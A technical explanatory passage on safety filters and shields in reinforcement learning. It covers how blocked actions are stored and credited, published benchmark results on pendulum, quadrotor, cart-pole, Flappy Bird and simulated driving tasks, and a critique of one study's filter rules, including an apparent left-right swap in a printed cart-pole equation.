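Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and the next state s′ is in front of the stairwell. The network's estimates there are −20 for turning left, −26 for turning right, and −12 for driving straight. The ordinary target is −1 − 12 = −13, and the restricted target is −1 − 20 = −21. With the ordinary target, the agent overestimates the value of the previous state by 8 points. The error then spreads to earlier states, so the agent heads towards the stairwell from across the floor. More training won't fix this, because the robot never drives straight there and so never gets the data that would correct the −12.

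DDPG's target has no maximum over actions to restrict, so the equivalent fix is to pass the actor's action for the next state through the filter before the critic evaluates it.

An agent that stores proposed actions doesn't need the restriction, because it has data on "straight" in that state. The value it learns for "straight" is the value of what the filter does instead.

Politowicz and colleagues store the executed action and say that this guarantees convergence to the optimal policy. Storing the executed action isn't enough to guarantee that, because with an unrestricted maximum it leads to the error just described. It is also hard to reconcile with their argument that the permissibility rule can be incomplete because the agent generalises from unsafe actions. If every stored action has passed the filter, the agent has no examples of the rule's listed unsafe actions to generalise from.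 It can still learn from failures that the rule didn't prevent or from the good results of permitted actions, but it doesn't learn from a successful left turn that driving straight would have gone badly.

### Crediting a replaced action

Researchers describe the update rule of Alshiekh and colleagues in conflicting ways. Politowicz and colleagues say it credits the reward to the originally chosen action, and partly blame this for the poor results of the comparison method they based on it. Krasowski and colleagues list it under "safe action", but add that Alshiekh and colleagues also propose using both records.

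In the original paper, Alshiekh and colleagues update the agent on both the blocked action and the executed one. The executed action always gets the reward it earned, while the blocked action gets either a punishment or the same reward as the executed action. The punishment option matches what Krasowski and colleagues call "both". The same-reward option isn't among their four options, since it combines the naive and safe-action records without any penalty.

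Each description therefore leaves something out. If Politowicz and colleagues credited only the proposed action in their version, they didn't test the original rule. Crediting the blocked action also doesn't necessarily lead to a bad policy. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that their agent may keep choosing unsafe actions under the same-reward option, but consider this harmless because the shield always replaces them with safe ones.

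The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one. If the agent ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it can make four updates from a single step, one for each blocked action and one for the action the shield picks. In a 15-by-9 grid world where a robot had to visit two regions without hitting the walls or a moving opponent, only the version with three ranked actions and no punishment for blocked actions found the optimal path. The versions that used punishments or proposed a single action settled on a worse path. The punishments shouldn't have changed which path was best, since an agent can avoid them all by proposing safe actions. They more likely affected how the agent searched for it.

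### The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues (2023) compared these options on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent balances a pendulum upright. In the other, it has to keep a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor can move only in a vertical plane.

The experiments used five algorithms: deep Q-learning, PPO with discrete actions, PPO with continuous actions, and two off-policy actor-critic methods related to DDPG (TD3 and SAC). Each setup ran with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. All filters used the same precomputed set of safe states, so differences in their results come from how each filter handled flagged actions.

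No filtered agent violated the safety requirement, whereas the unfiltered agents violated it during training on both tasks, even after their performance had levelled off. Replacement gave the highest average reward across the five algorithms and overrode the agent much less often than projection did. Adding a constant penalty whenever the filter intervened further improved average reward and reduced the number of interventions.

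Results differ widely between algorithms, which the averages don't show. The table below gives the rewards of trained quadrotor agents that used random replacement. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentage is the share of steps on which the filter changed the action.

| Stored record | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
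| Proposed action with penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| Executed action | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) |
| Both | −0.36 (41%) | −0.38 (32%) | −0.21 (6%) |

The results for executed actions fit the theory well. With both versions of PPO, which is on-policy, the filter ended up overriding the agent on more than four steps in five. The agents had hardly learned to fly the drone, and random permitted actions were keeping it in the air. TD3, which is off-policy, did slightly better with this record than with any other, although its four results are too close to rank.

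The penalty clearly helped continuous PPO here but did nothing for TD3. When the backup was a fixed safe controller, the penalty improved TD3 from −0.26 to −0.20 and discrete PPO from −0.34 to −0.19, but continuous PPO fell from −0.27 to −0.31. A penalty is therefore a sensible default, though it doesn't always help. Krasowski and colleagues warn that in other environments it may need careful tuning, or may fail because the agent finds a way to exploit it.

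Replacement wasn't the best method for every algorithm either. TD3 scored −0.16 with masking, better than any of its results with replacement. The best backup policy also varied. Random actions worked better than the fixed controller for discrete PPO when no penalty applied, but worse for continuous PPO. Krasowski and colleagues say it remains unclear how much the backup policy matters, especially for more complex tasks.

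Agents with replacement and a penalty also outperformed the average unfiltered agent. On the quadrotor, that average was low because unfiltered TD3 scored −0.90 and unfiltered continuous PPO scored −0.86. Unfiltered discrete PPO scored −0.11 with no violations once trained, which equals the best filtered result in the table. For discrete PPO, then, the filter made training safe but did not improve the trained agent's performance.

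Two small stabilisation tasks are limited evidence for choosing a method. In both, staying safe is nearly the same as achieving the goal, since a drone that hovers in place is also safe. A filter could hurt performance more for a delivery robot whose shortest route runs past a stairwell.

### Training with the filter in the loop

A designer could also train the agent without a filter, in a setting where crashes do little harm, and add the filter only when the agent is deployed. Because the agent has never trained with the filter, it may keep choosing forbidden actions that the filter keeps blocking, which makes the machine jerk back and forth. Control engineers call this *chattering*.

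In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured the benefit of using the filter from the start of training. They trained PPO to fly a simulated drone along a figure-eight. The permitted area was 5 percent smaller than the figure, so following the path perfectly would take the drone outside it. Their filter used a model of the drone to check whether a safe plan still existed. If none did, the filter made the smallest correction that would restore one.

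They made three changes to ordinary training. They filtered the actions and stored the proposed ones. They subtracted a penalty that grew with the size of the correction:

$$r_{\text{stored}} = r - \alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{prop}} - a_{\text{exec}} \rVert^2$$

They also started episodes only from states in which the filter could find a safe plan. Their penalty, unlike a constant one, distinguishes a slightly unsafe proposed action from a very unsafe one.

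With all three changes and α = 1, the drone broke a constraint on 0.22 percent of training steps, compared with 82.8 percent for ordinary training without penalties. The remaining violations occurred because Bejarano and colleagues had softened the constraints so that the filter could always find a solution. When they tested both agents with the filter on, the one trained with it earned 214.1 out of a possible 250, and the other earned 200.2. The filter-trained agent's control signals also changed less abruptly, by 7.5 on their measure compared with 16.4 for the other agent.

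The gain in return mostly disappears when the comparison is with an agent trained without the filter but with a well-chosen penalty for violations, which earned 210.3. Results were similar on a real drone after training in simulation. Out of a possible 375, the agent trained with the filter scored 316.1, compared with 311.7 for ordinary training with a violation penalty and 263.5 for ordinary training alone. The better argument for filtering during training is the number of violations it prevents, since even the best penalised agent in the main simulation broke a constraint on 67 percent of training steps.

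Whether a filter speeds up training depends on whether one measures time or the number of steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) reports that training with a filter typically takes longer than training without one and adding it afterwards. In the main simulation by Bejarano and colleagues, each step took about five times as long with all three changes, but the agent needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200. Each step on a real machine takes time and wears out parts, so needing fewer steps may be worth the extra computing. A hand-written permissibility rule takes almost no time to check, so it avoids most of this trade-off.

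*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats the filter as part of the environment. When the filter replaces an action, the agent receives the reward and next state that the replacement produced, but attributes them to the action it proposed. It receives no penalty and is not told that a filter exists. In the experiments, an agent trained with SAC drove a simulated car in two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. The car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or leaving a walled area in one task, and circle quickly inside the walls in the other.

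The stricter filter simulated what would happen if a backup controller took over after the proposed action. It allowed no violations in either task across five random seeds. Another filter, which needed less computation, relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than training without a filter. Final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered agent. Learning was noticeably faster only in the circling task, probably because high speed near a wall both earns rewards and causes crashes there, so the filter had more bad attempts to remove.

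Penalties aren't necessary for good performance while the filter stays on. Filtered training can use different kinds of filters. For example, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) cites CBF-RL, which filters training actions with control barrier functions. These functions slow a system down as it nears the edge of a safe region.

### Removing the filter after training

A filter based on a hand-written rule takes very little compute to run, so the obvious choice is to leave it on, but it can't be used outside the simulator if it needs information that only the simulator provides. In an experiment with the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, for example, Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield's inputs from the simulator's internal state, while the agent saw only the screen.

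The warehouse robot shows what can go wrong. In front of the stairwell, turning left is worth −20, and the true value of driving straight is terrible. What the agent believes about driving straight depends on how it stored the blocked steps:

- With the naive record and a fixed backup, it has learned −20, the value of the left turn that the filter made instead. Once the filter is gone, nothing steers it away from the stairs.
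- With only executed actions stored, it has no data, and the network's estimate might be −12. The robot then drives straight into the stairwell.
- With a penalty of 5, it has learned −25, so it turns left. This value is wrong too, but it puts the two actions in the right order.

Masking has the same problem as storing only executed actions, because the agent never tries the masked ones. In both cases the agent behaves perfectly during training, but its training record doesn't show how it will behave afterward.

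Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter from their trained agents and measured the return again:

| Penalty weight α | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the agent depended so heavily on the filter that it could barely fly without it. At α = 1, the setting with the highest filtered return, return fell by 85 percent when the filter was removed. A penalty ten times larger reduced the filtered return by less than 2 percent and preserved average performance after removal, although results without the filter varied much more between runs.

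However, return doesn't measure safety, and every agent violated constraints once the filter was off. Larger penalties reduced the number of violations, but even the largest didn't eliminate them. Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on even for agents trained with penalties. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude the same about their punishment option, because the final policy isn't guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. The guarantee that Oh and colleagues prove also assumes that the agent uses the same filter during and after training.

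A designer who has to remove the filter can at least count how often it still intervenes at the end of training. In the quadrotor benchmark, the filter intervened on 13 percent of steps for TD3 with random replacement and a penalty, so removing it would soon lead to an unsafe action. Even a rate of 0.1 percent means one flagged action every 20 seconds on a drone that makes 50 decisions a second. The count may also understate the risk, because it covers only states that the agent reached with the filter's help. After its first unfiltered mistake, the drone may be in a position it never encountered in training and has not practiced recovering from.

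## What did the cart-pole and Flappy Bird experiments show?

Politowicz and colleagues tested their filter on three simulated tasks. Two, cart-pole and Flappy Bird, have only two actions and rules simple enough to check by hand. The third, lane keeping, has continuous steering. On both two-action tasks, the filtered agent reached a good policy in fewer episodes than the same agent without a filter, by a wide margin on cart-pole and a narrow one on Flappy Bird. They did not count failures during training, so it is hard to tell how many the filter prevented.

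### The cart-pole rule

The cart-pole simulation comes from OpenAI Gym, a library of standard test problems. The agent receives four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle from vertical (θ), and how fast that angle is changing (θ̇). Every 0.02 seconds it must push the cart left or right with a fixed force; it cannot do nothing. According to *Cart Pole*, from the documentation for Gym's successor, Gymnasium, an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. Politowicz and colleagues also ended each episode after 200 steps, so a perfect score is 200 and takes four simulated seconds.

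If the pole is falling to the right, the agent can catch it by pushing the cart to the right, so that the base moves back underneath. Pushing left makes the fall faster. The 2024 rule forbids this second kind of push, but only in a danger region where two conditions hold:

- the pole tilts more than 3 degrees from vertical, and
- it is still falling outward.

The backup policy is the other push.

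Every episode starts outside this region. Gymnasium draws each of the four starting values at random between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole starts within 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees) of vertical. The filter therefore never affects the agent's first push.

The second condition lets through some actions that make the pole fall outward. Suppose the pole leans 5 degrees to the right but is swinging back at 0.1 radians per second. It is outside the danger region, so the filter allows the agent to push left, which leaves the pole falling outward again at about 0.22 radians per second. The filter can intervene only on the next step.

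Where the rule does apply, the agent has no choice, because it has only two possible pushes and the rule forbids one. O'Reilly's *Applying simple policies to a cartpole game*, an extract from a programming textbook, presents nearly the same rule as a complete hand-written policy, which pushes right if the pole tilts right and left otherwise. The filter imposes that policy when the pole tilts more than 3 degrees and lets the agent learn what to do at smaller angles. Some of the faster learning should therefore come from the designer supplying part of the solution. Testing an agent that pushed at random with the filter on would have helped show how long the rule alone can keep the pole up.

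### One push at 4 degrees

Suppose the pole leans 4 degrees to the right and is falling outward at 0.5 radians per second. Google (2020) published a port of Gym's cart-pole code, which computes the pole's angular acceleration as

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - T\cos\theta}{l\left(\frac{4}{3} - \frac{m\cos^2\theta}{M}\right)}, \qquad T = \frac{F + m\,l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta}{M}$$

Here g = 9.8 is gravity, m = 0.1 is the mass of the pole, M = 1.1 is the mass of the pole and cart together, and l = 0.5 is half the pole's length. The force F is +10 for a push to the right and −10 for a push to the left.

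At 4 degrees, sin θ is 0.0698 and cos θ is 0.9976, so the denominator is 0.621. A push to the right gives T = 9.09 and an acceleration of (0.684 − 9.070)/0.621 = −13.5 radians per second squared. A push to the left gives T = −9.09 and an acceleration of (0.684 + 9.068)/0.621 = +15.7. The accelerations differ in size because gravity adds 1.1 in the direction of the fall whichever way the agent pushes.

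The code then moves the simulation forward by 0.02 seconds:

| Push | Angular acceleration | Tilt after one step | Angular speed after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −13.5 rad/s² | 4.57° | 0.23 rad/s |
| Left | +15.7 rad/s² | 4.57° | 0.81 rad/s |

The tilt after one step is the same in both rows because the code updates the angle using the old speed. The push changes the speed first and the angle one step later. A filter that predicted only the next angle could not distinguish the good push from the bad one. The hand-written rule can, because its author already knew which push slows the fall.

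How far the pole tilts next depends on how many times the agent pushes the wrong way before it corrects itself. If it pushes right from the start, the tilt peaks at 4.8 degrees. The peak is 6.5 degrees if it first pushes left once, and 9.1 degrees if it first pushes left twice. After three pushes to the left, the pole passes 12 degrees even if every later push is to the right.

One or two forbidden pushes therefore don't end the episode, so Assumption 1 does not literally hold for this rule. The assumption's other half, that failure receives the lowest reward, is doubtful even when the pole falls. Politowicz and colleagues give the reward for failing as 0, but standard Gym gives a reward of +1 on every step, including the one that ends the episode. Unless they changed this, a failing push received the same immediate reward as any other, and the agent lost only the rewards from later steps.

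### The printed equation

Politowicz and colleagues also write the rule as an equation. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$A_{\text{blocked}}(s) = \begin{cases} \{\text{push cart left}\} & \text{if } \theta < -3^\circ \text{ and } \dot\theta < 0 \\ \{\text{push cart right}\} & \text{if } \theta > 3^\circ \text{ and } \dot\theta > 0 \end{cases}$$

In the example above, θ is 4 degrees and θ̇ is 0.5, so the second line applies and the filter blocks the push to the right, which is the push that would keep the pole from falling. The description in words forbids moving the cart away from the side the pole is tipping toward, so it would block the push to the left instead.

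Whether the printed equation and the words conflict depends on which way the pole tilts when its angle is positive. In the O'Reilly extract, an angle above zero means that the pole tilts right, and Google's code also draws a pole with a positive angle leaning right. In both Gym's *Cart Pole* and Gymnasium's documentation, action 0 pushes left and action 1 pushes right. Under Gym's conventions, the equation therefore forbids the corrective push. It would match the words if Politowicz and colleagues had measured the angle in the opposite direction, but they list θ only as "pole angle" and mention no change to Gym's convention.

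A filter that followed the printed equation would make the pole fall. Starting at 4 degrees, it would replace every push to the right with a push to the left, and the pole would pass 12 degrees on the sixth step, after 0.12 seconds. Even a pole barely moving and just past 3 degrees would fall within eight steps.

Most likely, the code followed the description in words and the printed equation has left and right swapped. Under the printed version, an untrained agent would lose almost every episode soon after the pole tilted more than 3 degrees, and it would be surprising if this made training faster. The good results don't prove that the experiments used the correct version, because a skilled agent can keep the pole within 3 degrees and never trigger the filter. Only the original code could settle the question. Anyone who reimplements the filter should check the direction before training.

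### Results on cart-pole

The base algorithm was double DQN, a variant of deep Q-learning that uses a second network to reduce overestimated action values. The agent converged to the optimal solution in about 200 episodes with the filter, but had not converged after 500 without it. The filtered runs also varied less around the optimum.

Politowicz and colleagues ran two other shields for comparison. One, based on Alshiekh and colleagues' method, computes its safe states before training. The other uses a model to simulate the future and rejects an action if every simulated path ends badly.

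The pre-computed shield did better than the permissibility filter at first, but its agent learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy. In the test run that Politowicz and colleagues plotted, the pole quickly became unstable and never recovered. They give two reasons. The safety definition covered only the pole's angle, but the cart could also end the episode by leaving the track. The agent also credited each reward to the action it had originally chosen, even when the shield had replaced that action.

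The first reason can't explain the difference between the two filters, because the permissibility rule also ignores the cart's position. The rule can even make matters worse by allowing only a push to the right when the cart is near the right-hand end of the track and the pole is falling to the right. The agent has to learn from failure to avoid that situation.

The second reason is more plausible, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends that the critic learn from the executed action. But if the pre-computed shield did worse because of which action was recorded, the experiment compared two ways of storing transitions as much as two ways of deciding what is safe. Running the pre-computed shield again with executed actions in the buffer would have separated the two effects.

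The model-based shield learned more slowly than the permissibility filter and ended with a worse policy. Politowicz and colleagues explain that their safety specification was incomplete, so the shield approved actions that later led to failure. In discussing Flappy Bird, they instead say the model failed to signal danger accurately in all three tasks. On cart-pole, they could easily have avoided an inaccurate model, since the short formula above gives the exact physics. If the specification was the problem, the result is weak evidence about model-based shields in general, because a designer with an exact model could add the ends of the track to the list of things to avoid.

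### Flappy Bird

In Flappy Bird, a bird moves steadily towards pairs of pipes and must pass through the gap between the upper and lower pipe. The agent can flap, which lifts the bird, or do nothing, which lets it fall. It earns 0.1 for each step without touching a pipe and 1 for each pair it clears. Hitting a pipe loses it 1 and ends the episode. Politowicz and colleagues cut off successful episodes at 1,000 points.

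The rule compares the bird's height with the next gap:

- if the bird is below the gap, it must flap
- if the bird is above the gap, it must not flap.

This time the equation matches the description, provided that height is measured upward, as in the published plots. The rule forbids nothing inside the gap, and it doesn't depend on the bird's speed or distance from the pipe.

As in cart-pole, this is much of what a player needs to know. It may help even more here, because the agent's network has to infer where the bird and the gap are from the pixels of the last four frames, while the filter reads both positions directly. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving the training process information that the agent lacks. Politowicz and colleagues present this as an advantage, which it is as long as the same information is available when the agent is in use.

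The filtered agent reached an average reward of 200, the threshold used for convergence, after 1,550 episodes, while Double DQN without the filter took 1,750. The filter cut the number of episodes by only about 11 percent, but this saved more than 20 hours of computing time.

On Flappy Bird, the model-based shield learned faster than every other method at the start, but its best performance was below that of both the permissibility filter and the unfiltered agent. Which method looks best therefore depends on how long the designer is willing to train. Politowicz and colleagues emphasise the final result, but the fast start might matter more on a physical machine, where early failures are expensive.

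The pre-computed shield prevented every action that the rule defined as unsafe, but its agent still failed to learn the game. Politowicz and colleagues call the shield a "crutch" because the agent relied on it to stay in safe states and never learned how to act in them. They also blame, again, how rewards were credited. The result shows that an agent can score perfectly on their measure of safety, by avoiding every forbidden action, and still keep hitting pipes.

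### How far the results can be trusted

The main weakness of the experiments is that Politowicz and colleagues did not count failures during training. They measured the total reward in each episode, averaged over five runs. On cart-pole, this gives some indication of safety because the reward is roughly the number of steps survived. Any episode that scores well below 200 ended with a fallen pole or a cart off the track. The filtered agent took about 200 episodes to reach the maximum reward, so it may have failed in a large share of those episodes.

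Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour was not perfect from the start. They explain that an agent still has to learn the task, and that this kind of shield guarantees safety for only one step. This is reasonable, but it makes the missing count of failures more important. If the filtered agent failed 150 times and the unfiltered one 450 times, the filter would have cut failures by two thirds, but training would still be far too dangerous for a real machine.

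*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) had measured safety on cart-pole directly several years earlier, as the probability that a randomly chosen state from a run is safe. A later paper, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, records the number of unsafe episodes separately from the reward.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) shows why it is useful to count safety violations separately from reward. In one of its tasks, an agent had to cross a map while avoiding a military zone and, during school hours, the area around a school. Two methods without a shield also solved the task consistently. But a shielded agent that learned its estimates of danger during training had 87 percent fewer total violations than one of them and 83 percent fewer than the other, a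 difference that would not have shown up in a comparison of final rewards.

The direct evidence of safety in the 2024 study comes from tests in which Politowicz and colleagues ran each method's best-performing policy once and marked the steps on which it took an unsafe action. On cart-pole, the filtered agent took no unsafe actions, while the unfiltered agent eventually took some and lost the episode early. Because each test was a single run of the best policy, it can show that a method can produce safe behaviour, but not how often it does.

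The traces also define "unsafe" by the same rule that the filter enforces. If the filter was on during the test, it would have blocked every forbidden action, so their absence doesn't show what the agent had learned. If the filter was off, the result would be much more impressive, because it would show that the agent had learned to avoid those actions by itself. Politowicz and colleagues don't state whether the filter was on, but they credit it with keeping the agent safe, which suggests that it was.

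Politowicz and colleagues also stopped each plot at peak performance. They explain in a footnote that many applications only need the best policy, which a designer can extract and keep regardless of what happens if training continues. That is fair for a simulator, but "convergence" then means only that an agent reached its peak, and the plots don't show whether it stayed there. One reason for using a filter is that agents can forget what they have learned. Someone training a real robot would also have to let it act to find out which policy was best.

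With five runs on each side, the cart-pole gap between 200 episodes and more than 500 is unlikely to be luck. The Flappy Bird gap between 1,550 and 1,750 could be luck, and Politowicz and colleagues don't test whether it exceeds the normal variation between runs.

Tuning is a bigger concern for the cart-pole result. Politowicz and colleagues took settings such as the learning rate from earlier work and did not search for better ones. This was not obviously unfair to the unfiltered agent, since researchers had chosen those settings for learning without a filter. But an agent that can't balance the pole after 500 episodes may have poor settings, and tuning both versions could shrink the filter's advantage. The same concern applies to the two rival shields, which Politowicz and colleagues had to set up for tasks the shields' designers may not have considered.

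Politowicz and colleagues also report that the rule saved significant implementation time. They did not measure this time, but the claim is plausible because the rule fits in two lines. Shielding, the alternative, has since become easier to use. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that shields have seen little use because they required expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering. Their software library computes a shield from a model and a safety property, and attaches it to a standard Gymnasium environment in a few lines of code. The designer still has to supply the model, so a hand-written rule keeps its advantage where no model exists, but it has lost much of that advantage for cart-pole, where the model is already known.

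No one appears to have published a replication of either experiment. Researchers continue to test shields on cart-pole, but with different methods. For example, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) learns a model of the system during training and hands control to a backup controller when the model predicts that the agent's choice could make recovery impossible. It also lets the agent act freely most of the time, but it needs a backup controller and a known safe region before training starts. Goodall did not compare it with a permissibility rule. Replicating the 2024 cart-pole experiment would take little computing time or code, since each episode lasts at most 200 steps and the filter is two lines long. Researchers could count the failures during training, run the filter in both directions, and test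 the trained agents with the filter on and off.

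## What have filters done in simulated driving?

Several filters have eliminated crashes while agents learned to drive in simulation, and most of them use a model of how the car moves. Politowicz and colleagues tested a hand-written rule that uses only the car's position on the road. It made learning much faster, but on bends it can forbid correct steering and permit incorrect steering.

### The lane-keeping task

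The third task in the 2024 study runs in TORCS, an open-source car racing simulator, where the agent has to keep a car on the track. El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues had proposed deep reinforcement learning for this kind of task in *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (2016), when they saw no successful use of reinforcement learning in cars.

The agent controls only the steering, from −1 (full right) to 1 (full left). It observes the car's angle, its speed in three dimensions, and its position δ, which is 0 in the middle of the road, −1 at the right edge and 1 at the left edge. It can't see the road ahead, so it notices a bend only when the car's angle or position starts to change.

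Every step on the road earns 0. Leaving the road earns −200 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts about 5,000 steps, or two laps. Each episode therefore totals either 0 or −200, so the learning curve shows what share of the cars left the road. This makes it more informative about safety than the curves for the other two tasks. It doesn't show how far the cars got, because one that leaves the road at the first corner scores the same as one that leaves it just before the finish.

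The rule forbids steering further outward once the car is more than halfway from the centre to the edge:

$$A_{\text{blocked}}(s) = \begin{cases} \{a < 0\} & \text{if } \delta < -0.5 \\ \{a > 0\} & \text{if } \delta > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The backup policy reverses the sign of the proposed steering. Suppose the car is at −0.6, on the right side of the road, and the agent proposes −0.2, a gentle right turn. The filter blocks this and executes +0.2, a gentle left turn. At −0.4, the filter would allow the same proposal.

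### The rule on a bend

Politowicz and colleagues argue that steering towards the edge is intuitively unsafe and cannot be part of the best solution. But the rule checks only which way the agent turns the wheel, and on a bend the car can steer towards an edge without getting closer to it.

Suppose the road is 10 metres wide, the car's axles are 2.5 metres apart, and full steering turns the front wheels by 20 degrees. The car is at −0.6, which is 3 metres right of the centre, and points along the road. To follow a bend to the right, it has to drive a curve with a radius of 50 metres, which requires steering of about −0.14. The filter blocks this action and executes +0.14 instead, which turns the car left.

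After about 5 metres the car reaches −0.5 and the rule no longer applies, but the car now points about 11 degrees to the left of the road. To straighten out, the agent has to steer right more sharply than the road bends. At moderate speed this causes only an unnecessary swerve, but at high speed the tyres may not have enough grip left to do it.

The blocked action was permissible under the original definition. A car that stays on the inside of the bend and finishes both laps earns 0, the highest possible score. The agent can earn the same score by staying nearer the middle, so the mistake does little harm here. It would matter more in a race, where the inside line is often the fastest.

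The opposite error is more dangerous. If the road bends to the left instead, the car at −0.6 is on the outside of the bend, 2 metres from the edge. With no steering, it leaves the road after about 14 metres, or 0.7 seconds at 20 metres per second. The rule permits driving straight, and also a left turn that is too gentle, because neither is a right turn.

A better rule would compare the proposed steering with the steering needed to follow the road, and would also account for the car's angle, which the agent already observes. The filter could get the road's curvature from the simulator, but a real car would need a map or a camera.

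### When the proposed steering is tiny

Politowicz and colleagues say the reversed steering must be safe because it turns the car away from the edge. Whether it turns the car in time depends on how strong the originally proposed steering was.

Suppose the same car is at −0.6 on a straight road, but points 5 degrees towards the right edge. If the agent keeps making the same proposal, the results are:

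| Proposed steering | Executed steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The car leaves the road after about 23 metres |
| −0.01 | +0.01 | The car leaves the road after about 30 metres |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | The car drifts another 14 centimetres, then turns back |
| −1 | +1 | The car goes into a turn with a radius of 7 metres |

The filter corrects bad proposals well but barely corrects nearly neutral ones. In this example, any proposal weaker than about −0.014 takes the car off the road. The strongest proposal makes the turn too tight, because ordinary tyres cannot hold a 7-metre turn above roughly 30 kilometres per hour.

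The size of the correction should depend on the danger, not on the size of the agent's mistake. A fixed controller that steers according to position and angle would do this with only one more line of code.

### Results of the lane-keeping rule

Despite these flaws, the filtered agent converged in about 40 episodes, while DDPG without a filter struggled to find a solution. If convergence means that the cars stayed on the road for both laps, each filtered car left the road at most about 40 times before converging. That is a large improvement for a two-line rule, but still far too many accidents for a real car.

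As with the other two rules, part of the improvement probably comes from the filter doing some of the agent's job. Reversing the steering in the outer half of the road acts as a crude steering controller, which keeps the car on the road longer and fills the replay buffer with examples of recovery. The unfiltered agent eventually learned to drive safely in its test run, so the rule made learning faster but wasn't essential to it.

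The pre-computed shield required a simpler version of the task with five steering settings. The agent trained with it learned a competitive policy, but its best performance was below the permissibility filter's. Momentum often carried the car very close to the right edge. Politowicz and colleagues believe that the agent relied on the shield for control and never learned the consequences of its actions. This is plausible, but the coarser steering and the different way of crediting blocked actions could also explain the result.

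The model-based shield did much worse. Its simulations kept finding a safe future even when the car was dangerously close to the edge, so it approved actions that led to failure. As on cart-pole, this result is weak evidence about model-based shields in general, because a more accurate model or a longer simulation could have revealed the danger in time.

### Looking ahead on a race track

Looking ahead worked well in another TORCS experiment with DDPG. In *Two-Stage Safe Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Autonomous Racing*, Niu, Hu and colleagues trained an agent to steer, accelerate and brake on a track with sharp turns and hairpins. Its inputs included 19 distance readings to the edges of the track, so unlike the lane-keeping agent, it could detect a bend before reaching it.

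In the first of two training stages, the agent drove slowly while a safeguard predicted its next position with a *bicycle model*, which simplifies a car to one front and one rear wheel. The safeguard accepted an action only if the predicted position was far enough from both edges and the car could stay safe for one more step by steering as hard as possible. Otherwise, whatever the agent had proposed, a simple controller chose the steering from the car's angle and its distance from the centre, and braked if steering wasn't enough.

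In the second stage, a learned safeguard took over and the agent began to drive fast. This safeguard used a neural network, trained on data from the first stage, to predict several steps ahead.

Niu and colleagues compared this method with plain DDPG and two other safety methods. One of these predicts a single step ahead and corrects unsafe actions. The other uses a Lyapunov function, a mathematical tool for checking that a system stays stable. A violation means that the car hit something or left the track:

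| Method | Violations in 2,000 training episodes | Completed test runs, training track | Completed test runs, five new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 1,735 | 70 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Single-step safety layer | 458 | 92 of 100 | 57 of 100 |
| Lyapunov method | 816 | 84 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Two-stage method | 0 | 100 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

The two-stage agent was also the fastest on the training track, averaging 127 kilometres per hour compared with 104 for plain DDPG. The safeguard alone does not account for the difference, because this agent also practised at low speed first and was penalised for unsafe proposals in the second stage. The other agents trained with a different reward.

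On the new tracks, neither the two-stage agent nor the Lyapunov agent had any violations, but the two-stage agent failed to complete 26 of 100 runs and the Lyapunov agent failed to complete 82. A car can avoid violations by stopping or crawling, so violation counts should be reported with a measure of success.

When Niu and colleagues skipped the first stage, the agent had 331 violations during training, but it ended up equally fast and completed 94 of 100 test runs. The hand-written knowledge therefore mattered mainly early in training, before there was enough data for the learned safeguard. The safeguard prevented all violations when it predicted four or five steps ahead, but results got worse from six steps onward because the network's prediction errors accumulated.

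### Rules for speed and distance

A simple filter can also take speed into account. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) trained a DDPG agent to stay two seconds behind another car on a straight, single-lane highway. The agent controlled only the accelerator and brake.

A *safety cage* is a rule that sets a minimum amount of braking. The first cage uses the time headway TH, which is the distance to the car in front divided by the agent's own speed:

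$$b_{TH} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } TH > 1.6 \\ 1 - 0.5\,TH & \text{if } 1.0 < TH \le 1.6 \\ 1.5 - TH & \text{if } 0.5 < TH \le 1.0 \\ 1 & \text{if } TH \le 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Here 0 is no braking and 1 is full braking. The second cage uses the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the difference in speed. It starts to brake at 2.5 seconds and brakes fully at 1 second. The car applies the strongest of the braking values from the first cage, the second cage and the agent.

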